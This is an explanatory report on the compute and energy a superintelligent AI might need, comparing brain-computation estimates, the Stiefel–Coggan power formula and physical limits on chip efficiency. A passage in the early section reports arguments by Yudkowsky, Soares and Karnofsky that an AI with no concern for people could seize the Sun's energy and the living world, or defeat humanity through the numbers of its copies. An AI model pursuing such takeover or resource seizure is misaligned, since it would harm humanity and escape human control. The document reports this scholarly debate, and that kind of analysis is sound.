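# Compute and Energy Limits on a Superintelligent AI, Compared with Humanity's Share

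## Compute, energy and the questions in dispute

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, which need electricity. Factories can make only so many chips in a year, and power plants can deliver only so much electricity. For some years, scientists, economists and AI researchers have argued over what these limits mean for a superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. No such system exists yet. Some of these experts think a superintelligence could never outdo eight billion human brains, each of which uses less power than an old-fashioned light bulb. Others think a good desktop computer might be enough to match one person. People need energy too, so there is also disagreement over whether machines and people would compete for the same supply, and who would lose.

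### Compute

Compute means processing power, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

The word "compute" covers two quantities with similar abbreviations. FLOP/s is the number of operations that a chip, or a building full of chips, can do each second, so it describes a stock of hardware. FLOP is the total number of operations done. The difference is like that between a car's horsepower and the miles it has driven. A small stock of chips can do an enormous number of operations if it runs for long enough.

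Chips differ in speed, so analysts add up their capacity in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. This is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. An H100 performs about 2×10^15 operations a second (FLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers, which can explain why two sources seem to disagree by a factor of two.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) at around 10^26 operations. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, the job would take about 400 million years. A single H100 chip running at its full rated speed would need roughly 1,600 years, and a hundred thousand of them would need about six days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

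An AI's performance depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is how much compute a given level of performance takes. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) illustrates this with video games. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do whatever mental work a person can.) The Super Nintendo, a games console of 1990, had a processor running at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Looser imitations had run well in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs. They needed some patches and got the odd pixel wrong, but the game was plainly the same. How much hardware a task needs therefore depends heavily on how faithfully and how cleverly someone writes the program.

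Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and its engineers find a way to get the same results with a tenth of the operations. Its physical compute has not changed, but its effective compute is now that of 100,000 chips running the old software. A cap on chips therefore limits physical compute, but effective compute can still grow as long as algorithms keep improving.

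### Power and energy

Power is to energy what FLOP/s is to FLOP. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period of time, which engineers often give in watt-hours (watts multiplied by hours).

According to Ostrovsky, an American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day, or about 1,200 watts on average. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) around the clock therefore uses as much electricity as some 830,000 of these households.

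Even specialists blur the distinction between energy and power. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) gives an equation for the "energy use" of a superintelligence, but the result is in watts, a unit of power. This doesn't affect the paper's comparison with the generating capacity of the United States, which is also in watts. But it would be a mistake to compare the same number directly with a country's yearly consumption in watt-hours.

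A machine can run only if the grid or the turbine next door can supply enough power at that moment, while the energy it uses over time determines how much fuel it burns and what the bill is. Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add one per cent to its electricity use. All the world's AI computing together nevertheless draws tens of gigawatts. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated wattage gives too low a total, because less than half of the power entering an AI data centre goes to the chips, and a good part of the rest goes to cooling them.

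### Training, inference and copies

Developers train a modern AI model by running a vast body of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a user's request or act on it.

A reply takes roughly 10^14 operations, on Ostrovsky's figures, so one frontier training run uses as many operations as a trillion replies. That run is only the last stage of development, and companies use many times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release.

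Because of this gap, anyone with enough hardware to train a model in a reasonable time can run a very large number of copies side by side on the day training ends, a point that comes up often in arguments about superintelligence. The weights are a file that its owner can load onto as many machines as can hold it, and every copy starts with everything the training produced. A hundred thousand H100s have a combined speed of 2×10^20 FLOP/s, enough on paper for two million replies every second, though fetching data from memory takes time, which lowers the real number.

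Byrnes points out that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work, and that the next engineer takes just as much again. He reports that the writer Holden Karnofsky has put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference and suspects that the ratio for future algorithms may be closer to the one for brains. Either way, copying a trained AI takes little compute. The owners of a new and much better algorithm could also run it almost at once on chips that are already installed, without waiting for new factories. Researchers call this stock of available hardware a compute overhang.

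### Four questions

Discussions of these limits tend to run several questions together:

1. Is there enough compute and energy for a superintelligence to exist at all?
2. If the supply of chips and power stopped growing, would such a system stop improving?
3. Would it need more compute than humanity, with every brain counted as a computer, in order to overpower humanity?
4. Would it, or whoever owns it, take energy that people need?

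If a superintelligence cannot exist, the other questions are settled. Otherwise, answering one does not settle the rest. Even if no machine can match all human brains combined, a much smaller one might still outwit the people it deals with. A freeze on new chips might not stop engineers, or the AI itself, from improving the software. The owner of a data centre can take electricity from a town legally by outbidding it, so taking energy does not require conquest. And a system strong enough to take everything might leave people their share if it cared about them.

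Authors also estimate the needs of different systems, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Stiefel and Coggan's main figure is for a system with three times the combined intelligence of eight billion people. Byrnes considers a single AI that thinks at human speed and is as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn raw compute into every kind of useful work, however much compute that takes.

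### Who answers what

Stiefel and Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, give the most pessimistic answer to whether a superintelligence can exist. They calculate that one running on present-day chips would need between a thousand and a trillion times the generating capacity of the United States, and conclude that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. They do not call it impossible in principle, and they suggest that hardware much closer to biology might make one possible.

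At the other end of the range, Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once someone has found the right algorithm and spent a few years refining it. He treats the compute needed for training separately, and with less confidence.

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, republished 2026) that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better at everything. Chips are scarce and only AI needs them, which he calls a producer-specific constraint, so it would make economic sense to save them for the most valuable jobs, leaving other work to people. He treats energy as an exception because people need it too. In a model by the Yale economist Restrepo, wages stay above zero, but workers' share of total income approaches zero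 as compute grows.

Both economists assume that people own the machines and that markets or governments decide who gets what. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drop that assumption. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with no concern for people would not give up even the small fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that it could harvest both the Sun and the living world. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two call this the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI. In the comments under Soares's essay, the researcher Paul Christiano disputes their confidence.

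It is disputed whether an AI must out-compute humanity to defeat it. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky says he thinks AI of merely human ability could be enough, if its copies quickly came to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In 10^15, the exponent 15 is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10^18 is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger. Gaps of that size are normal in this field. Many of its figures are Fermi estimates, rough calculations that multiply several informed guesses together, so the errors in those guesses multiply too.

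The brain is the best example. Joe Carlsmith, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that this requires more than 10^21, a million times as much. Byrnes considers 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. When he wrote, the median answer of 108 people to a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3×10^17, three thousand times his figure, though they used a different test for human-level AI.

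A brain-equivalent is the number of FLOP/s assumed to be enough to do what one human brain does. With Carlsmith's 10^15 as the central value, a reasonable working range is 10^13 to 10^17, which spans a factor of ten thousand.

Even a range this wide is useful for some questions. At the low end, one H100 equals 200 brains, and at the high end it takes 50 H100s to equal one brain. AI companies own hundreds of thousands of these chips, so they have the raw processing power to match a single brain anywhere in the range, though they may lack the software. The comparison with humanity as a whole is much more sensitive to the estimate. Matching eight billion brains would take 40 million H100s at the low end and 400 billion at the high end, so where the true figure lies could determine whether machines are close to overtaking people or far from it.

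These gaps also matter less when compute is growing quickly. Ostrovsky reports that the power needs of AI data centres have been doubling roughly every year, and their compute grows faster still because newer chips do more operations per watt. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so if that pace held, a thousandfold disagreement about how much compute a superintelligence needs would be a disagreement of less than ten years about when the hardware would be available.

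Large gaps between estimates can also show which assumption causes them. Stiefel and Coggan's lowest and highest results are about ten orders of magnitude apart, and the whole difference comes from whether the machine has to beat one human brain or all eight billion.

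## Estimates of the energy a superintelligence would need, based on the human brain

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so researchers estimating the energy needs of a machine with the same abilities usually start there. Most first estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain, then multiply by the energy the computer uses per operation. Engineers can measure the energy per operation, but the number of operations is much harder to estimate. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers have to decide what in a brain counts as an operation.

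### Counting signals between neurons

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most detailed attempt. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He looked for an amount of computing that would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is steel. You could work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

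Carlsmith gives most weight to counting signals. A neuron sends out electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the synapses together receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. If computing the effect of each one takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when the brain's 10^11 neurons should fire adds about the same amount, at 100 to 1 million operations a second per neuron.

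This count rests on the assumption that a process inside a cell affects thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. If that is right, a model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith also assumes that learning fits within the same range, and that slower chemical messengers and the brain's non-neuronal cells would add little to the total. Many of the experts he interviewed were sympathetic, but not all. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that they may have leaned towards low numbers.

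The brain's energy budget supports low estimates of neurons' firing rates. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites a calculation that neurons averaging more than 3.1 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

### Simulating the neurons in detail

If a cell's inner workings do matter, the estimates rise quickly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the number of operations per millisecond that several standard computer models of a neuron need. The simplest treats the neuron like a leaky bucket that fills with incoming current and fires when it is full, and it takes 4 to 40 operations. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the channels that let charged atoms in and out of the cell, and it takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. For 10^11 neurons, the simplest model needs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s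 and the Hodgkin-Huxley model roughly 10^17, not counting the synapses or the separate branches of each cell.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in software. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought three levels of detail most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour 10^22, and a model that also includes their chemistry 10^25. The estimates that AI Impacts collected from various authors range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

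Much of that spread comes from disagreement over how much of the brain's detail to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider this unresolved and say only experiments can settle it. The answer may also depend on the purpose, since someone who wants to preserve a particular person's memories and character has reason to copy more detail than someone who only wants a machine that does equally good work.

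### Comparing the brain with machines

Another approach is to find a task that both a computer and part of the brain can do, and scale up from there. Carlsmith tried this with an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2, which takes about 10^9 operations to label a picture. People recognise around ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guessed that human-level classification would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that it uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his guesses "very made-up", and less favourable guesses raise the estimate to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

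Estimates based on the retina vary more widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and movement, for which 10^9 calculations a second are enough. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina does much more than that, and neural networks that predict its output in more detail need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the brain. Neither result is very strong evidence, because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain.

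AI Impacts compared how fast brains and supercomputers move information by estimating how many connections each can cross in a second. Nobody knows whether brains have the same balance between communication and arithmetic as supercomputers, but if they do, the brain's computing power is between 9×10^15 and 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s.

The brain's energy use gives another way to check estimates of its computing power. In a 1989 calculation described by Sandberg, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the energy a nerve signal needs to jump from one gap in the fibre's insulation to the next. This gave 2×10^15 jumps a second, and Merkle estimated that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second. Carlsmith used the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. By that limit, a perfect computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7×10^21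 ordinary FLOP/s, or 10^21 with 8-bit numbers. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may not compute in a way that resembles FLOP, but it is one reason he thinks a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s is unlikely.

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly build on the same material. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same number but raises it to about 3×10^16 on the grounds that brains are highly efficient, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, but only as a unit of measurement. It doesn't claim that a computer with that capacity would reproduce a mind.

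*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates: a range of 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s, and a separate figure of 6.2×10^18 FLOP/s based on the brain's storage capacity. The range comes from assuming that every neuron does a full calculation 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, its maximum firing rate. If the brain's energy budget limits neurons to an average of about three spikes a second, that assumption overstates their activity several hundred times.

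### The Stiefel–Coggan formula

Stiefel and Coggan doubt that it makes sense to give a brain a speed in FLOP/s at all. They compare power with power instead: what a computer draws while simulating brain tissue in detail, against what the real tissue uses. Their formula is:

**E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s**

- E_ASI is the power the superintelligence needs, in watts.
- E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
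- f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation.
- G is the number of humans the machine has to outdo.
- s is the margin by which it has to outdo them. They choose three, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

The most important number is f, which they take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. They reach it in four steps:

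1. Simulating 10 million mouse neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours for each second of brain activity.
2. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so a simulation of one at the same slow pace would draw 2.7 gigawatts.
3. They divide this by 12 watts to get the efficiency gap, which they give as 9×10^8.
4. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so they multiply by 3×10^4 and arrive at f = 2.7×10^13.

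The third step contains a mistake. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25×10^8, a quarter of the published figure, so f should be about 6.8×10^12.

With the published f, outdoing one person takes 12 × 2.7×10^13 × 1 × 3 = 9.7×10^14 watts, and outdoing eight billion people takes 12 × 2.7×10^13 × 8×10^9 × 3 = 7.8×10^24 watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. Correcting the error in f lowers these figures to 2.4×10^14 and 1.9×10^24 watts. The United States had 1.2×10^12 watts of generating capacity at the time. Even the smaller corrected figure is 200 times that capacity, so the error doesn't determine whether the argument holds.

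The brain's 12 watts has no effect on the estimate, because f is calculated by dividing by 12 watts and the estimate then multiplies by 12 watts again. The result is the power of a Blue Brain-style simulation of a human brain running in real time, about 8×10^13 watts, multiplied by G and s. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on whether such a simulation is a fair measure of the energy that thinking requires.

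The simulation also implies a figure in FLOP/s for running a brain in real time, although the paper doesn't give one. The simulation needed about 1,460 trillion operations a second. If it sustained that rate for eight hours, each second of activity in 10 million neurons took 4×10^19 operations. A whole human brain would then need 4×10^23 FLOP/s, which is 400 million times Carlsmith's central value and falls between Sandberg and Bostrom's two most detailed levels.

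On this accounting, one second of human thought uses 7.8×10^13 joules. An H100-equivalent draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the same energy could power about 10^26 operations at full rated speed. Training a frontier AI model takes roughly that many operations.

Stiefel and Coggan nevertheless consider their f too low. The simulation leaves out many things that affect how a brain processes information, including much of the chemistry inside cells and the changes that come with learning. They also point out that part of the brain's 12 watts keeps cells alive, so the computing itself must use less than 12 watts.

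### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection that intelligent behaviour doesn't require simulating the chemistry of a neuron. They agree that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's structure, but argue that it would have to do the same amount of computation in some other form. They compare this to an ox and a car, which are very different but do the same work when they pull a cart a given distance. A single neuron responds to its inputs in complicated ways, so they argue that whatever replaces it will have to be about as complicated. In their view, shortcuts through clever programming would produce something too brittle to count as truly intelligent.

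The cart comparison works because physics determines how much work it takes to move a cart, but no comparable law sets the number of operations needed to reach a conclusion. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds. The computer handles the list in a compact form, while the person has to process each item with a slow, general-purpose mind.

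Byrnes uses multiplication to make a similar point. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly more computation. An estimate based on the simulation would measure the computation needed to simulate transistors rather than the computation needed to multiply.

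Stiefel and Coggan set aside AI's successes in limited fields such as chess, mazes and written text, because a system that does one thing well isn't generally intelligent. This is reasonable up to a point, since a fast sorting program doesn't prove that general intelligence takes little energy. But it leaves very little evidence for their premise. If every task a machine does with little energy counts as limited, only a finished human-level AI could show that they were wrong.

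Their argument also has a logical gap, which a reader pointed out in *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar case made by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers. The resources needed to simulate a brain are an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, but showing that such an AI can't be built requires a lower bound.

If leaving out biological detail cut the energy needed by a factor of 1,000, the paper argues, this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. That is true for eight billion brains, but one brain would then need a thousandth of 9.7×10^14 watts, or 0.97 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts). This is less than the generating capacity of the United States, so by the paper's own figures the country could run such a machine, though it would be extremely expensive.

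### Sandberg's reply to Krauss

Sandberg had addressed an earlier version of the argument in 2016. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. Krauss said computers would have to double in efficiency about 40 times to match the brain, which would take 120 years at three years per doubling.

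Sandberg calculated how much computation Krauss's 10 terawatts implied for a single brain. The average computer then in use used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, which gave 4×10^20 operations a second, more than most published estimates. Efficiency had also been doubling every 1.57 years rather than every three, which would cut the 120 years to 63. On newer hardware, at 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 4×10^20 FLOP/s takes about 300 megawatts, although this compares an average computer of that time with a specialised chip doing low-precision arithmetic.

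His main objection is that a machine may not need as much computation as a brain. One simplified neuron model takes 13 operations per millisecond, while the full Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200, and the simpler one may capture the behaviour that matters. Specialised hardware can save another factor of 10 to 100. Chips can also directly perform some useful calculations that neurons can at best approximate, such as inverting a large matrix (a grid of numbers). He thinks the brain proves that a system this efficient can exist, but not that a machine needs the same resources. He admits that nobody can know the real minimum until someone understands intelligence.

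*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a very sceptical case about AI without assuming that a machine must match the brain's computation. It argues that if AI as cheap as human labour does arrive by 2043, this will almost certainly be because engineers found a way to use far less compute than the brain. On its estimates, an AI that needed only a thousandth of the brain's compute would still require chips to become 100 times cheaper and more energy-efficient.

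### How little might be enough

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals and lowers it. He thinks 10^13 to 10^14 spikes cross the brain's synapses each second and that one operation is enough for each spike, which gives his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s.

He defends the single operation with another comparison to transistors. A full physical description of a transistor has dozens of adjustable parameters, but in a digital chip all that matters is whether it is on or off. Neurons are also extremely complicated, but the part of their behaviour that matters for thinking might come down to a few simple logical rules, as it mostly does in a model he cites of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

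Replies to his essay focused on how real chips work. Graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Most neurons in the brain have no link to most others, so a chip that processed the brain's connections as a full grid would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. For this reason, one critic put the true requirement at 10^17 FLOP/s. He added that a chip has to fetch each connection's strength from memory before using it, and that this alone would take about 100 gaming cards. Another reader counted 68 trillion connection strengths at one byte each and concluded that just storing them would take hundreds of data-centre chips, costing about $24 million.

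Byrnes replied that the second reader's count assumed a programmer would copy the brain connection by connection. The brain may represent a piece of information as a scattered set of active cells in a huge pool, but software could give it a serial number. In his essay, Byrnes estimates that a person's learned knowledge takes up less than 100 billion bits, or about 12 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a gaming graphics card. The first critic agreed that the brain probably holds far less information than its number of connections suggests, but argued that compact storage is slow to use, so a fast system would still need a lot of memory. Byrnes disagreed. He reasoned that if the brain's many connections saved it operations, it should do more thinking per operation than a compact system such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but he thought it did less.

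The critics have some support on memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips, rather than raw speed, now limit simulations of mammal brains, and Carlsmith says that his own estimates assume enough memory. Byrnes's claim about a single gaming PC is therefore much less secure than his claim about FLOP/s. But the dispute makes little difference to the energy estimate. If the critics are right and matching one brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, that requires 50 H100-equivalents and 75 kilowatts.

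### The formula with current hardware

Stiefel and Coggan compare their formula to the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to put in their own values. The simplest way is to replace the Blue Brain simulation with a FLOP/s estimate and a modern chip.

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, matching it takes half an H100-equivalent, which draws 750 watts. With the paper's margin of three, outdoing one person takes 2,250 watts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. Outdoing eight billion people takes eight billion times as much, or 18 terawatts. The table gives the results for other estimates of the brain's computation.

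| FLOP/s per brain | Basis | Three times one person | Three times eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of the range | 23 W | 0.18 TW |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 230 W | 1.8 TW |
| 10^15 | Central value | 2.3 kW | 18 TW |
| 10^17 | High end of the range | 230 kW | 1,800 TW |
| 10^21 | Energy limit with 8-bit numbers | 2.3 GW | 18 million TW |
| 4×10^23 | Blue Brain level of detail | 0.9 TW | 7 billion TW |

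At the central value, the single-person result is about a hundred billion times lower than the paper's corrected one. Leaving out biological detail accounts for a factor of about 400 million, and the hardware for the remaining factor of about 250. Part of the hardware difference arises because AI chips use less precise numbers than biological simulations normally do, so the bottom row is probably too low. Even by the paper's figures for Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 12 kilowatts.

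These estimates cover the energy for running a superintelligence but not for training it, which could take much more energy than running a single copy. They also assume that someone has written the right software.

Energy isn't a serious obstacle anywhere in the normal range for a machine that has to outthink one person. At the central value, the electricity would cost about 23 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably far more than necessary, the machine would need about as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce.

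For all of humanity, the result is 18 terawatts, which is 15 times the American generating capacity in the paper and close to the total power humanity uses from all sources. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, the machine would need only 15 per cent of that American capacity, but at 10^17 it would need about a hundred times as much power as humanity uses.

The paper's conclusion now depends mainly on G. At the central value, all of the generating capacity of the United States could power a machine with three times the combined computing power of about 530 million people, but not of eight billion. Stiefel and Coggan chose eight billion for G because human achievements come from groups. Their formula assumes that a group's output is proportional to its size, although they also say that ten people working together don't produce exactly ten times the output of one. It also assumes that a superintelligence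 would have to outdo everyone on Earth at once. Measurements of the brain can't settle whether it would, because that depends on conflict and strategy.

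## Physical limits on computing and on energy use on Earth

If matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, current hardware needs about 750 watts to do it. This figure will fall as chips become more efficient, and physics determines how far. Physics also determines how much energy people and machines can use on Earth before their waste heat warms the planet. Most of these limits are too far from present technology to show whether a superintelligence is possible, but ordinary silicon chips could reach their efficiency limit in about 20 years.

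### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T, the minimum is:

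**E = kT ln 2**

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 2.9×10^-21 joules at room temperature (300 kelvin). An H100-equivalent, including its share of servers and cooling, uses about 7×10^-13 joules for each 8-bit operation, roughly 260 million times as much.

But one operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and rounding the answer to 8 bits turns 16 bits into 8. The inputs can't be recovered from the answer, so about 8 bits are erased. The research organisation Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), adds a little for intermediate steps and assumes ten erased bits per operation. This raises the minimum to about 3×10^-20 joules per operation and shrinks the gap to a factor of 26 million.

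Real circuits erase far more than ten bits, because every logic gate overwrites its previous output. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a very lean circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, about 30 of which switch during each multiplication. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Many of these transistors handle other number formats or control the flow of data.

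A transistor also needs much more than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 to work reliably, because heat makes electrons move randomly. If a bit sits behind an energy barrier E, the chance that it flips by accident is roughly e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5×10^19 switches a second. A barrier of 40 kT would then allow about 60 errors a second, and a barrier of 60 kT about one every three months. A usable switch therefore needs nearly 90 times the Landauer minimum. Cooling the chip lowers kT, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

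### How much better silicon chips can get

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, which builds logic out of complementary pairs of transistors. Ho and his co-authors, from the research group Epoch and MIT, estimated how efficient it could become. They found that wires matter at least as much as transistors. Whenever a signal changes, the chip charges up a wire and later throws that energy away as heat. Their formula for the energy of one operation is:

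**E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)**

- Q is the energy lost when one transistor switches.
- N is the number of transistors that switch, and also the number of wires the chip charges.
- C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, meaning how much charge it holds per volt.
- L is the average length of a wire.
- V is the supply voltage.

Smaller transistors shorten the wires, but the capacitance, C, hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage is the most promising way to save energy, because the energy used per switch is proportional to the voltage squared. Cutting it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce that energy by a factor of 49. Much below 0.1 volts, a transistor's "on" and "off" states become too similar for complex circuits to work.

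The researchers gave each quantity a wide range and randomly sampled combinations by computer. Their central estimate is 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, this is about 200 times more energy-efficient than an H100, give or take a factor of five.

A 200-fold improvement would greatly reduce the energy a superintelligence needs. If servers and cooling improved at the same rate, matching one brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would take less than 4 watts. A machine with three times the computing power of all humanity would need about 90 gigawatts instead of 18 terawatts. That is about 7 per cent of the American generating capacity that Stiefel and Coggan used for comparison. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the machine would still need 9 terawatts.

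The limit also affects costs. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for $30,000 in August 2023, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If chips keep getting cheaper to make but stop getting more efficient, electricity will become the main expense.

The estimate doesn't apply to computers that work in a fundamentally different way, such as analogue chips, chips that compute with light and chips that do arithmetic inside their memory. It also excludes reversible computing, which avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information at each step to run backwards, and it charges and discharges its wires gradually to recover most of the energy. In principle, such a machine has no minimum energy per operation.

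In practice, reversible computing would have to be slow. The energy lost in gentle charging is inversely proportional to the time each switch takes, so a circuit that wastes a hundredth as much energy runs at about a hundredth of the speed, and a hundred times as many chips are needed to do the same work in the same time. The machine must also store its intermediate results or use further operations to undo them. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework the circuits so that signals arrive in step, which is very difficult in CMOS. Reversible computing would therefore save electricity but require far more hardware, which is uneconomical while chips cost ten times as much as the power they consume.

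### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and neuroscience, thinks the gap between the brain's efficiency and the physical limit is much smaller than a factor of a million. A smaller gap leaves an AI that has just matched the brain less room to improve its hardware. He has used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation in days or hours, and returned to it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* after a critic challenged his physics.

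Cannell starts with the brain's wiring. He argues that moving a bit one nanometre along a wire takes about as much energy as one reliable switch, or 10^-19 joules. The brain has about a billion metres (10^18 nanometres) of wiring, which carries around 10 bits a second on average, so by his estimate the wiring needs about 1 watt.

Cannell then adds the energy used by synapses. A synapse's response to a spike is roughly a multiplication, done with charged atoms instead of digits. Individual atoms behave so randomly that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them, close to the number that crosses a real synapse. Each response takes about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 responses a second add between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain actually uses 10 to 20 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size and design.

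Some readers disputed the wiring rule. One pointed out that a 100-metre Ethernet cable uses less than a tenth of the energy per nanometre that Cannell's rule gives for carrying data. Cannell replied that his rule correctly predicts the capacitance of real wires. The rule may be a good guide to wires packed as tightly as those in a brain or a chip, but not a law of nature. His conclusion fits Ho and colleagues' result fairly well, since a CMOS chip at its limit would need between a fifth and a third of the brain's power to run at 10^15 FLOP/s.

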